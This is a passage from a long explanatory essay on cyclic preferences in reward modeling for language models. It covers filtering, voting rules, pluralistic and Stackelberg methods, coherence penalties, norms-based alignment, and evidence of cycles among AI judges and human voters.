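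Liu, Zhang and colleagues say their argument holds only if verdicts are right more than half the time, there are at least four responses (preferably eight), a true ranking exists, and cycles come mainly from random error. They acknowledge that responses can excel in different ways, and that the filter may delete valid preferences where real cycles dominate.

In the A/B/C example, each response has one win and one loss, so the algorithm has to break a three-way tie arbitrarily. If it starts with A, it deletes C's win over A and gives A the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer C to A. The size of each majority makes no difference, because the arrows record only which response won.

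Huang and colleagues built a dataset in which such a deletion would be wrong. They took responses that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and chose three that formed a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality. A fourth response beat all three. A single ranking can match at most five of the six comparisons in each set, but their model, which can represent cycles, learned to predict all six. It learned the three comparisons involving the best response first, then the cycle. Every label was correct for the quality it concerned, so a filter that removed one would have deleted accurate information.

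Filtering can also make a language-model judge more consistent without making it much more accurate. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter on a judge's training data, discarding about 20% of the comparisons. The share of responses in cycles fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while discarding a random 20% had little effect. But agreement with the majority of human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. There was little room for improvement, since the annotators agreed with one another only about 66% of the time. This low agreement also makes it hard to tell which discarded comparisons were mistakes.

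### Skywork's cleaning pipeline

The Skywork team gathered comparisons from more than 40 public sources and looked for labels that conflict with careful human judgment. It didn't draw graphs or search for cycles.

The first stage covered about a million comparisons. Language models tagged each one with its type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and a guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a "gold" set, using search engines and AI models. Language models labeled the rest after seeing similar gold examples. The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these labels, tested it on the gold set, and fetched more comparisons like the ones it got wrong. The team repeated this eight times, which concentrated the labeling on comparisons that a single score fitted badly.

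In the second stage, the team trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone and used it to screen the remaining millions of comparisons. One way into the final dataset required a comparison's original label to agree with this gold model and with either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges. The final dataset contained 26 million comparisons, and 14 million were discarded. For an experimental model, the team also reversed the labels of the discarded comparisons and trained on them, which raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

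Because the gold model gives each response a single score, keeping only the preference labels that agree with it breaks every cycle, whether a careless label or a real disagreement caused the cycle.

When people checked samples of the screened data, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The pipeline corrects many bad labels, but these figures cover comparisons of all kinds, so they don't show how often a comparison in a cycle was a mistake.

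The human standard also leaves out some disagreement. Annotators followed the written guideline for each comparison instead of their own taste, prioritized objective and uncontroversial cases, and discarded pairs they could not decide. The Skywork team acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences. On the gold set, the team's labeling method matched the human labels on 93% of objective comparisons and 84% of subjective ones. The team says that cycles cluster among the subjective and contentious comparisons, where its labels are least accurate and real disagreement is most likely.

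### What each mistake costs

One possible mistake is to treat noise as a real cycle. In the example with true rates of 55%, 55% and 60%, suppose five judges per pair happen to produce a cycle of three 3–2 majorities. The minimax policy would then give each response a third of the time, and people would prefer A to its answer 55% of the time. The loss is small because the responses were nearly equal to begin with. Filtering this cycle would do no better on average. The three majorities are equal, so the developer would have to pick one to delete at random, which would put A first a third of the time.

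Noise does more damage when it affects a whole dataset. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations in which the reward models' choices fell further short of the best available as more of the labels became nearly random. Noise could harm a preference model more, because its predictions don't have to fit a single ranking, so it can also learn accidental cycles.

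Erasing a real disagreement is a mistake that is harder to undo. In the A/B/C population, a clear majority prefers one specific alternative to whichever response the filter ranks first. Collecting more judgments doesn't help, because the filter deletes one of the three majorities again. Anyone who later sees only the filtered data can't tell that people disagreed.

This is a reason to ask more judges about a cycle before deleting anything, but more judgments are expensive. The Skywork team paid roughly $0.10 to $0.70 per human label, so 101 judgments on each of three pairs would cost about $30 to $212. A developer can afford that for a few hundred contested prompts, but not for millions.

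## The case for resolving the cycle

Asking more judges can show that a cycle is real, but not what a developer should do about it. In the A/B/C example, the model still has to give an answer. Those who would resolve the cycle accept that all three majorities may be sincere, but they want the model to follow one consistent standard instead of choosing at random. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) argues that randomness can be undesirable in applications that need consistency and reliability. Proposals differ on where the standard should come from.

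### Breaking the cycle with a voting rule

The easiest source is a voting rule, which needs only the percentages that the developer already has. Ordinary reward training already applies one, because Bradley–Terry rewards rank the responses by Borda score (their average support against the other responses) when labelers compare every pair equally often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds whatever causes the labelers to disagree. The table adds up each response's support instead of averaging it, which gives the same order.

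| Response | Support against the other two | Total | People who rank it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% + 40% | 1.05 | 35% |
| B | 35% + 75% | 1.10 | 25% |
| C | 60% + 25% | 0.85 | 40% |

Each response's total is also the average score it would get if every person gave two points to their first choice and one to their second. B wins because few people rank it last.

Another rule discards the weakest majority in the cycle. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (Holliday, Mossé and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Condorcet. C leads A by only 20 points, the smallest of the three margins. Without that majority, A beats B, B beats C and nothing beats A, so A wins.

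Longer lists of responses can contain many overlapping cycles. A method called Split Cycle finds the majority with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discards all of these majorities at once. At least one response is always left unbeaten, because if every response still lost to another, the remaining defeats would contain a cycle, and the method would already have discarded that cycle's weakest majority. If several responses are unbeaten, the developer needs a further rule to choose among them. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) lists half a dozen rival methods for resolving cycles and asks why anyone should prefer one to the others.

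The case for Borda is that it favours responses with broad support. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and repeat the old complaint that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The case for dropping the weakest majority is that it overrules as few judgments as possible. In the example, the resulting order A, B, C contradicts 40% of the individual judgments, while the Borda order B, A, C contradicts 50%.

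Even if one response really is best, the statistical answer depends on what the developer wants to know and how many judgments there are. Suppose there is a true ranking, every judgment is independently right with the same probability above one half, and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand. Then the most probable ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest judgments, which is A, B, C. But a developer may only want to know which response is most likely to be the best. That response is B, the Borda winner, when the judgments are few and barely better than coin tosses, and A when there are many judgments.

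Irrelevant changes also affect some rules more easily than others. Adding copies of B makes A the Borda winner, as it did in reward training, whereas dropping the weakest majorities selects A with or without the copies. *Split Cycle* (2020) defends this method, arguing that clones and spoilers (losing options that change the winner) cannot affect it the way they affect many other rules.

Labelers can manipulate either rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda scoring gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, B wins under Borda scoring, though 40% of labelers rank A first. If a quarter of that group falsely rank C above B, the totals become 1.05 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.95 for C, so A wins. Under the weakest-majority rule, the 35% who rank A last can falsely rank C first. C then beats both A and B, which gives them their second choice instead of their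 last.

A developer can also break the cycle without noticing. If labelers never compare A with C, Bradley–Terry rewards rank A first, as if someone had discarded C's majority over A. Leaving out the comparison of A with B puts B first, and leaving out B with C puts C first. Pásztor and colleagues consider this dependence on the choice of pairs a defect of RLHF. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. If labelers have compared all three pairs, each response then has one win and one loss, so all three get the same reward and training doesn't favour any of them.

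Each of these rules involves a value judgment. Choosing B puts avoiding people's last choices ahead of respecting the 65% who prefer A to B. If the developer chooses A instead, the 60% who prefer C to A are overruled because their majority is the smallest. Developers should at least make this judgment knowingly, but in most reward training they make it by default.

### Finding out who was judging

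A developer with more information may not need to overrule anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which criterion they applied. Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly harms the students who need the grant.

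That example contains no cycle. Two groups with fixed rankings can't produce one, because the larger group wins every vote where they disagree. But the remedy is to tell the model whom it is answering, as it is for a cycle among three groups.

The proof that no reward fits the judgments in the A/B/C example relies on each response having a single score. If the score can also depend on the judge's group, then giving each group's first choice 2, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0 matches every individual judgment. The cycle disappears because it came from combining the groups' judgments, with a different combination of groups forming each majority, and no group's own ranking contains a cycle.

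The same remedy works for one person with several criteria. If a labeler prefers A for accuracy, B for brevity and C for tone, an AI has a consistent ranking to follow once it identifies which of these matters for the current request. It can often find out by asking the user.

Recovering the groups from anonymous data is much harder, because the mix of tastes usually can't be worked out from pairwise percentages alone. For example, every pair splits 50–50 if half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, but also if half ranks them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B.

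The A/B/C percentages happen to be an exception. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". On average, people agree with 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2 of them, which is the maximum, so everyone must agree with exactly two. Only the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B allow this. The 40% who reject "C beats A" must have the first ranking, the 35% who reject "A beats B" the second, and the 25% who reject "B beats C" the third. This reasoning assumes that everyone has a fixed ranking and makes no labeling errors. Even under those assumptions, a cycle with three majorities of 55% would be consistent with many different mixtures of groups.

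Asking each annotator for more than one comparison helps. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types in a population, while one is not. Many datasets already contain several judgments from each annotator, so keeping an anonymous identifier for each one could be an easy first step.

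When the identifiers are gone, a developer can still look for signs that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide spread suggests that judges were applying different standards. They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which labelers compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the training input didn't include which criterion they used. The method detected the missing criterion and gave uncertain scores where the two goals conflicted. Marking down responses with uncertain scores also made the preference model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

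That adjustment produces a single standard again, and a cautious one. It suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety better than one between people who like long answers and people who like short answers, because neither length is more cautious.

### Several rewards instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking. They weight the models so that the combined weight of those preferring one response to another matches the share of people who prefer it, without trying to recover the real groups. In the A/B/C example, three reward models with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% match people's preferences exactly, even though the majorities form a cycle.

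Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, but an approximate match needs few reward models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the number required for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Their practical method adds one model at a time, trains it on the remaining errors, and readjusts all the weights.

They built sets of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta language model, for each of four datasets with several judgments per comparison. On new prompts, sets of two to four models predicted the split of opinion better than any single ranking could, and using more than about six models improved the predictions little.

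The comparison is a weak test, because a single ranking has to predict a 100–0 split on every pair. Even if a ranking could match all three majorities in the A/B/C example, its average squared error would be 0.115. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts percentages. Each of its predictions in that example is about 17 points off, but its average squared error is only 0.03. The experiments show that a few rankings can represent disagreement, but not that those rankings predict it better than the reward models developers already use.

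Each reward can train its own policy, and Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the resulting set of policies:

- The system can generate an answer from every policy and show the user all of them, or combine them into one consensus answer.
- It can pick the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated.
- It can choose a policy at random in proportion to its weight.

The last option would give A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. These odds differ from the maximal lottery's, and people would prefer A to the last option's answer about 53% of the time. But the last option does more for minorities. In a 51–49 split between two responses, it gives the smaller group's choice 49% of the time, while the maximal lottery never does.

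Matching each user's preference removes the conflict most completely, since everyone in the example gets their first choice. But people may then hear only what they already agree with. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of rewards small because extreme personalization could reinforce biases and deepen polarization. On highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

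Personalization can't help when one answer has to serve everyone, as with a public notice or the default reply to a user the system knows nothing about. Knowing the groups then adds some information, for example that more people rank A first than B or C. But picking the answer that most people rank first is just another voting rule, and the 60% who prefer C to A can still object. Knowing how strongly people feel could help, but pairwise choices don't record that.

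### A first answer and a revision

Pásztor and colleagues turn the problem into a game with two moves. A policy called the Leader gives a response. A second policy, the Follower, sees that response and is trained to give one that people prefer to it. The Leader is trained to lose to the Follower as rarely as possible. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

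The Follower always sees the Leader's response before answering, so the Leader gains nothing by randomizing. Without a KL penalty, both can use fixed rules. Pásztor and colleagues work through Condorcet's paradox with groups arranged as in the A/B/C example. The Follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B. Each response faces its strongest rival, so the Leader chooses A, which still wins 40% of the time. Dropping the weakest majority also selects A, since both rules choose the response with the smallest defeat.

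The two rules can disagree when there are more responses. Suppose a fourth response, D, loses to each of the others by 55–45. Its worst result is 45%, better than A's 40%, so the Leader would give D, the only response that loses to all the others. Split Cycle would reject D because D beats no other response, so none of its defeats is part of a cycle.

The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another answer. The table shows what share of people in the A/B/C example would see their first choice after one, two or three answers.

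| Answers seen | Leader, then Follower (A, C, B) | Independent draws from the maximal lottery | Fixed list (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 34.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 65% | 55.4% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 68.5% | 100% |

The lottery does worst because it can repeat an answer. Pásztor and colleagues make the same comparison for three equal groups and get 67% for their method after two answers, against 56% for the lottery. But a fixed list that never repeats an answer does as well or better at every step, so the advantage over the lottery doesn't depend on the game. The best argument for the Follower's order is that everyone whose first choice isn't A prefers C to A. If B came second instead of C, a quarter of the population would like it less than A, which they had just turned down.

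The cycle remains, though. A user who keeps asking for improvements gets A, C, B and then A again, and a majority prefers each revision to the answer before it.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the Leader's answers tied with those of Nash-MD, the self-play method described earlier. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time and Nash-MD's 59.4%, according to a learned preference model. With an eight-billion-parameter model, revising raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, from 35.0% to 44.6%. But it cut accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, from 71.7% to 61.9%. A second draft can improve on a first without any cycle in people's preferences, so these results are more informative about the value of revising than about how to handle cycles.

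### Rewarding coherence itself

A developer could also train the model's own choices to be consistent, even if the human data are not. The MIT economist Andrews (2026) proposes this in *Revealed Rationality*, based on representation theorems, which show that choices satisfy certain conditions if and only if some well-defined objective could explain them. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is one of these, but it concerns preferences over every possible gamble. Andrews uses theorems that apply to a finite list of choices, so a developer can test a model on made-up problems without human labels.

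One test comes from the economist Sydney Afriat. The developer gives the model a budget and a list of prices, asks what it would buy, then repeats the question at other prices. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the model spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. When the prices are swapped, it spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left. No utility function that values having more of each good can explain both purchases, because each basket would have to be better than the other.

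The test measures the inconsistency by shrinking the budgets used in the comparison until the contradiction disappears. In this example that happens at 80% of the original budget, which gives a penalty of 0.2. Consistent choices get a penalty of zero. Andrews describes similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities and for choices that no combination of beliefs and utilities could explain. Developers could add such a penalty to the usual training objective.

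The penalty is appealing because its conditions capture everything that this standard of rationality implies for those choices, so a penalty of zero leaves nothing further to test. But the paper is a proposal and reports no training runs. The most relevant existing evidence, which Andrews takes from a 2023 study, is that GPT-3.5 already scored above 0.997 out of 1 on simple budget problems with two goods. Researchers would need harder problems to show whether the penalty improves anything.

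The larger difficulty for a developer facing a cycle is that coherence doesn't determine which objective the model should have. A model that ranks the responses C, B, A is as coherent as one that ranks them A, B, C, although the ranking C, B, A contradicts two of the three majorities. Andrews writes that a fully coherent model has a well-defined prior and utility function but that "both could be terrible", and he intends the penalties to supplement human feedback, not to replace it.

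He also recommends testing coherence within one assigned role at a time, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A personalized model that gives each of the three groups its favourite would look inconsistent if a tester pooled its answers, but it would pass if tested for one kind of user at a time.

### Agreeing on norms instead of adding up preferences

Andrews acknowledges that some researchers reject this whole framework for language models, and he cites *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). In that paper, Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system does not need one consistent ranking across everything it does. It may only need to be consistent within a particular task, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

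Tan and colleagues' main claim is that human preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. They point out that labelers in RLHF seldom report what they would personally like. Labelers instead apply a standard they were given to judge which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful. The developer should therefore aim at the standard, and choose one that suits the system's role.

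Tan and colleagues propose the good human assistant as the ideal for a general-purpose AI assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, helps people with hard choices without deciding for them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. A standard like this could resolve some cycles directly. If a labeler's preferences are cyclic because accuracy, brevity and tone each favour a different order, an assistant following a norm that accuracy comes first in medical answers would choose A.

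Norms can also change whose judgment counts. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a right to veto this, however large the majority. For judgments about whether content is harmful, Tan and colleagues would consider giving more weight to the people it would harm, who often understand the effects best.

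Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its norms, ideally agreeing on standards nobody could reasonably reject. But people disagree about norms too. Halpern and colleagues observe in their survey that a written constitution for an AI model is itself made by aggregating people's principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when those principles conflict. If the three groups in the A/B/C example voted on three candidate rules instead of three responses, their votes could form the same cycle.

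Tan and colleagues reply that agreeing on principles is likely to be far easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. They offer no evidence, but the claim is plausible. There are far fewer rules than responses, and people can give reasons for a rule, hear objections and amend it before anyone votes, whereas labelers usually choose between two finished texts on their own. If the parties can't agree and the system barely affects outsiders, Tan and colleagues would let each party run its own version. If the system could seriously harm others, they hope the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Those standards would rule out the worst answers but might still permit A, B and C.

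## Are the cycles real?

Negotiating norms and tracing hidden context are worth the effort only if people's judgments really form cycles. Researchers have often measured the number of cycles in AI judges' verdicts, but no comparable measurement seems to exist for people comparing AI responses to the same prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* noted in 2025 that the field lacked a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The case for real cycles in human feedback therefore rests on theory, elections and psychology experiments.

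### Does theory make cycles inevitable?

Liu and colleagues prove that, with the number of labelers fixed at three or more, the chance of at least one Condorcet cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences.

In their setting, each labeler has a consistent ranking drawn at random from a Luce model, which gives every response i a positive weight λᵢ. The labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle among n responses is at least

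1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Suppose three labelers rank a list of responses, and at most 60% of the population prefers any one response to any other. The labelers' majority preferences over any three responses form a cycle only if their rankings are the three rotations of one order, such as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. That happens at least 5% of the time. In a Luce model, how a labeler ranks one set of three responses is independent of how they rank another set that shares no responses with it. A list of 174 responses can be split into 58 such sets, so the chance that none of them has a cycle is at most 0.95^58, or about 5%.

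Yet the population in this example has no cycle, as long as the weights differ. In a Luce model, the share of people who prefer response i to response j is λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), so the majority prefers the response with the higher weight in every pair. This is also the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reward equal to log λ, so a reward model could represent the population perfectly. The cycles appear because the developer asked only three people.

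For any fixed list of responses with different weights, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the panel of labelers grows. This is consistent with the theorem because its constants depend on the number of labelers, so a larger panel may need a much longer list before a cycle becomes likely. The constants don't depend on the panel's size only when all the weights are equal, which means every pair of responses is exactly tied in the population. Chance then decides each majority, so three labelers produce a cycle among three given responses 5.6% of the time, and even a very large panel does so about 8.8% of the time.

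Liu and colleagues' result about Condorcet winners has the same limitation. They prove that the chance of having one also falls to zero as the number of responses, n, grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labelers and to nearly 1/n with very many. This holds even if one response has a much higher weight than the others, although that response is a Condorcet winner in the population.

A panel's cycles are real if the panel is the group whose opinions count, as with a committee of three. But when a developer hires 40 contractors to stand in for millions of users, the theorem supports the view that the cycles are noise, because it shows that a few labelers comparing many similar responses will produce cycles even when a single ranking describes the population exactly.

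Liu and colleagues also estimate what share of possible populations have a cycle. There are six ways to rank three responses, so a population is a mix of up to six groups. In their simulation, about 6% of mixes produced a cycle (the exact figure is 1/16). These cycles involve no sampling error, but the estimate treats every mix as equally likely, and real opinions usually have more structure. If everyone judges responses only by length, for example, and prefers whichever is closer to their own ideal length, the person with the median ideal is on the winning side of every vote. That person's ranking is consistent, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved a more general version of this result in 1948. Cycles are more likely when responses differ in several ways and people weigh those differences differently.

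### Three standards of consistency

Judges sometimes change their answers, so researchers test percentages instead of single choices. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) use two common standards in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. A third standard requires larger percentages. In the table, P(A, B) is the chance that a judge picks A over B. The first two standards apply when P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 50%.

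| Standard | Requirement | What a violation rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(A, C) is at least 50% | Any ranking that matches all the majorities |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(A, C) is at least as large as both P(A, B) and P(B, C) | One score per response, plus the same kind of independent error everywhere |
| Mixture of rankings | P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) is at most 1 | Any mix of consistent rankings |

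The A/B/C population violates the weak standard because its majorities form a cycle. But it is a mix of three consistent rankings, so it passes the mixture standard, with 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 = 1.

A violation of the strong standard is much weaker evidence of a cycle. If the three percentages are 60%, 60% and 55%, they violate it, but the ranking A, B, C still matches every majority.

### Splitting off the cyclic part

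A developer can also measure how much of a set of judgments a reward function could fit. Huang and colleagues split log odds into score differences and a cyclic remainder. The same split works for margins, which are easier to read.

Each response's score is its average margin, including a margin of zero against itself. In the example, A leads B by 30 points and trails C by 20, so its score is (30 − 20 + 0) / 3 = 3.3. B scores 6.7 and C scores −10. Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves the cyclic part.

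| Comparison | Margin | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| B over C | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| C over A | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

With three responses, the cyclic part is the average of the margins around the loop. Here it accounts for 88% of the total, measured by the sum of squares in each column.

Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. If everyone ranks the responses A, B, C, the margins around the loop are 100, 100 and −100, so the cyclic part is their average, 33.3. The score differences are 66.7, 66.7 and −133.3, and the last prevents a cycle because it opposes the cyclic part and is larger. A cycle appears only when the cyclic part is larger than every score difference that opposes it. Using log odds instead of margins avoids part of this problem, because their cyclic part is zero whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits.

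Margins have a different advantage, which is that they can show that some individual judgments were cyclic. A person with a consistent ranking contributes −33.3 or 33.3 points to the average around the loop, while one who answers in a cycle contributes −100 or 100. So if the cyclic part of a population's margins exceeds 33.3 points, some people must have answered in a cycle, which is another form of the mixture standard.

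Estimating the split from ordinary feedback is harder. Huang and colleagues trained a model with both parts on about 80,000 real comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 57.6% with a small Gemma model, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry, and 71.0% with a larger Llama model, against 70.1%. Gains of that size could come from the extra flexibility. Huang and colleagues also found that the two parts did not separate cleanly on real data, and suggest the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

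### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Cycle rates for AI judges vary widely. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures them on instructions from AlpacaEval, using answers from three models at a time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measures them on questions that need long explanatory answers.

| Judge | Material | Cyclic cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, clear gaps between models | 4.0% |
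| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three similar models | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval, all comparisons | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form questions | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long-form questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Long-form questions | 15.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles only slightly less often than the 25% expected from coin tosses. The order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the models being compared were similar, as we would expect if cycles were noise. But Yu and colleagues point out that AI judges can produce cycles either because the differences between answers are too small for them to notice or because each answer is best in a different way. Both could produce more cycles among answers of similar overall quality, so we can't identify the cause from the rates alone.

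Repeating the questions helps separate random errors from stable ones. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. Depending on the set, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, in four wordings and in both orders, and labeled the items with random letters.

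Their test has three steps.

1. They put the items in order of Borda score. For every set of three, they measured how far the top item's win rate against the bottom item fell short of the strong standard, then averaged these shortfalls.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts each win rate from the gap in Borda scores, with the one restriction that a larger gap never lowers the win rate. This represents a single ranking with independent errors.
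3. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets from the curve and checked how often the shortfall was as large as the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and it stayed larger when each wording and order was analyzed separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Some of the violations are real cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

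These results count strongly against the simplest noise explanation, in which each item has one score and every comparison adds the same kind of independent error. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the data. Their test doesn't establish this for every model and task, because a judge that is less certain about some items than others can violate the strong standard without any cycle. The paper also gives two violation rates for DeepSeek-R1 14B on cities, 5.7% and 42%, so it is unclear how common the violations are.

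### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model has several consistent rankings and picks one at random for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with some chance of a random answer, to every combination of model and task. In 19 of the 28 combinations, the fit gave substantial weight to more than one ranking. Four of these 19 fits had not converged properly: DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B on jokes, Qwen 2.5 14B on the moral dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 35B on isotopes. Fits that used nearly all five rankings are also less certain, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered five rankings less accurately than it recovered one.

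To check that the mixture wasn't just fitting noise, each fifth of the pairs was hidden in turn and its results predicted from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and isotopes. But mixing can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 7B needed only one ranking for isotopes and still had an excess shortfall of 7.7 points there, among the largest in the study.

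The factual tasks are the most useful for judging the noise view. City populations have a correct order, so a cycle among cities must contain a mistake. Denver is the 19th largest city in the US, but DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. More samples from the same model would measure these errors more precisely without correcting them, so a cycle can be stable and still be wrong.

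The noise view is therefore partly right about AI judges. Some of their cycles are errors that a developer should remove, but the errors aren't independent, which weakens filtering methods that rely on wrong verdicts being random. For factual questions, a better remedy is to check the answers against a reliable source or use a judge with knowledge of the subject.

### Cycles among groups of people

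The closest human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner in each of four sets of Arena votes, on text, vision, search and image generation. The text votes contain no cycle because they satisfy the weak standard, though they fail the strong one.

These votes compare whole chatbots, averaged over many prompts, whereas a policy has to choose between responses to one prompt. Averaging can hide cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4% to 8.5% of individual instructions, but the same researchers found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged its verdicts over all instructions.

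Large collections of human preferences often can't show whether cycles are real. Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but the cycle rates they report are for AI judges. More than 95% of the human preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In these, a comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Because the preferences follow the scores, they can't form a cycle, even if readers' own preferences were cyclic. In the human joke ratings that Chawla and colleagues drew on, five people judged each pair, but each of the 4,030 jokes was compared with only 14 others, so very few sets of three jokes have all three comparisons.

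People can also disagree deeply without producing a cycle. When Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, they found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% resembles neither. If these were three groups voting by fixed rankings, the largest would win every vote, so the majority preferences would match its ranking.

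Elections provide better evidence, because voters often rank all the candidates. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of published studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or about 9%. The rate for elections in general is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed more than 10,000 non-political polls held on it. He found cycles in about 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only about 2% of those with at least 100. One would expect this drop if many of the cycles were due to the small number of voters.

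Large electorates sometimes have real cycles. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister. But candidates often line up roughly from left to right, which makes cycles less likely. A language model's responses can differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution at once, so election results are only a rough guide to how often people's judgments of those responses form cycles.

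### Can one person's preferences be cyclic?

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky designed a test for cyclic preferences. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person may choose the one with the larger prize. The first and last gambles have obviously different chances, so the same person may choose the last, which completes a cycle.

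Tversky selected eight students who had seemed prone to this pattern in an earlier session and had them compare every pair 20 times. He concluded that most violated the weak standard. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his results with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one student.

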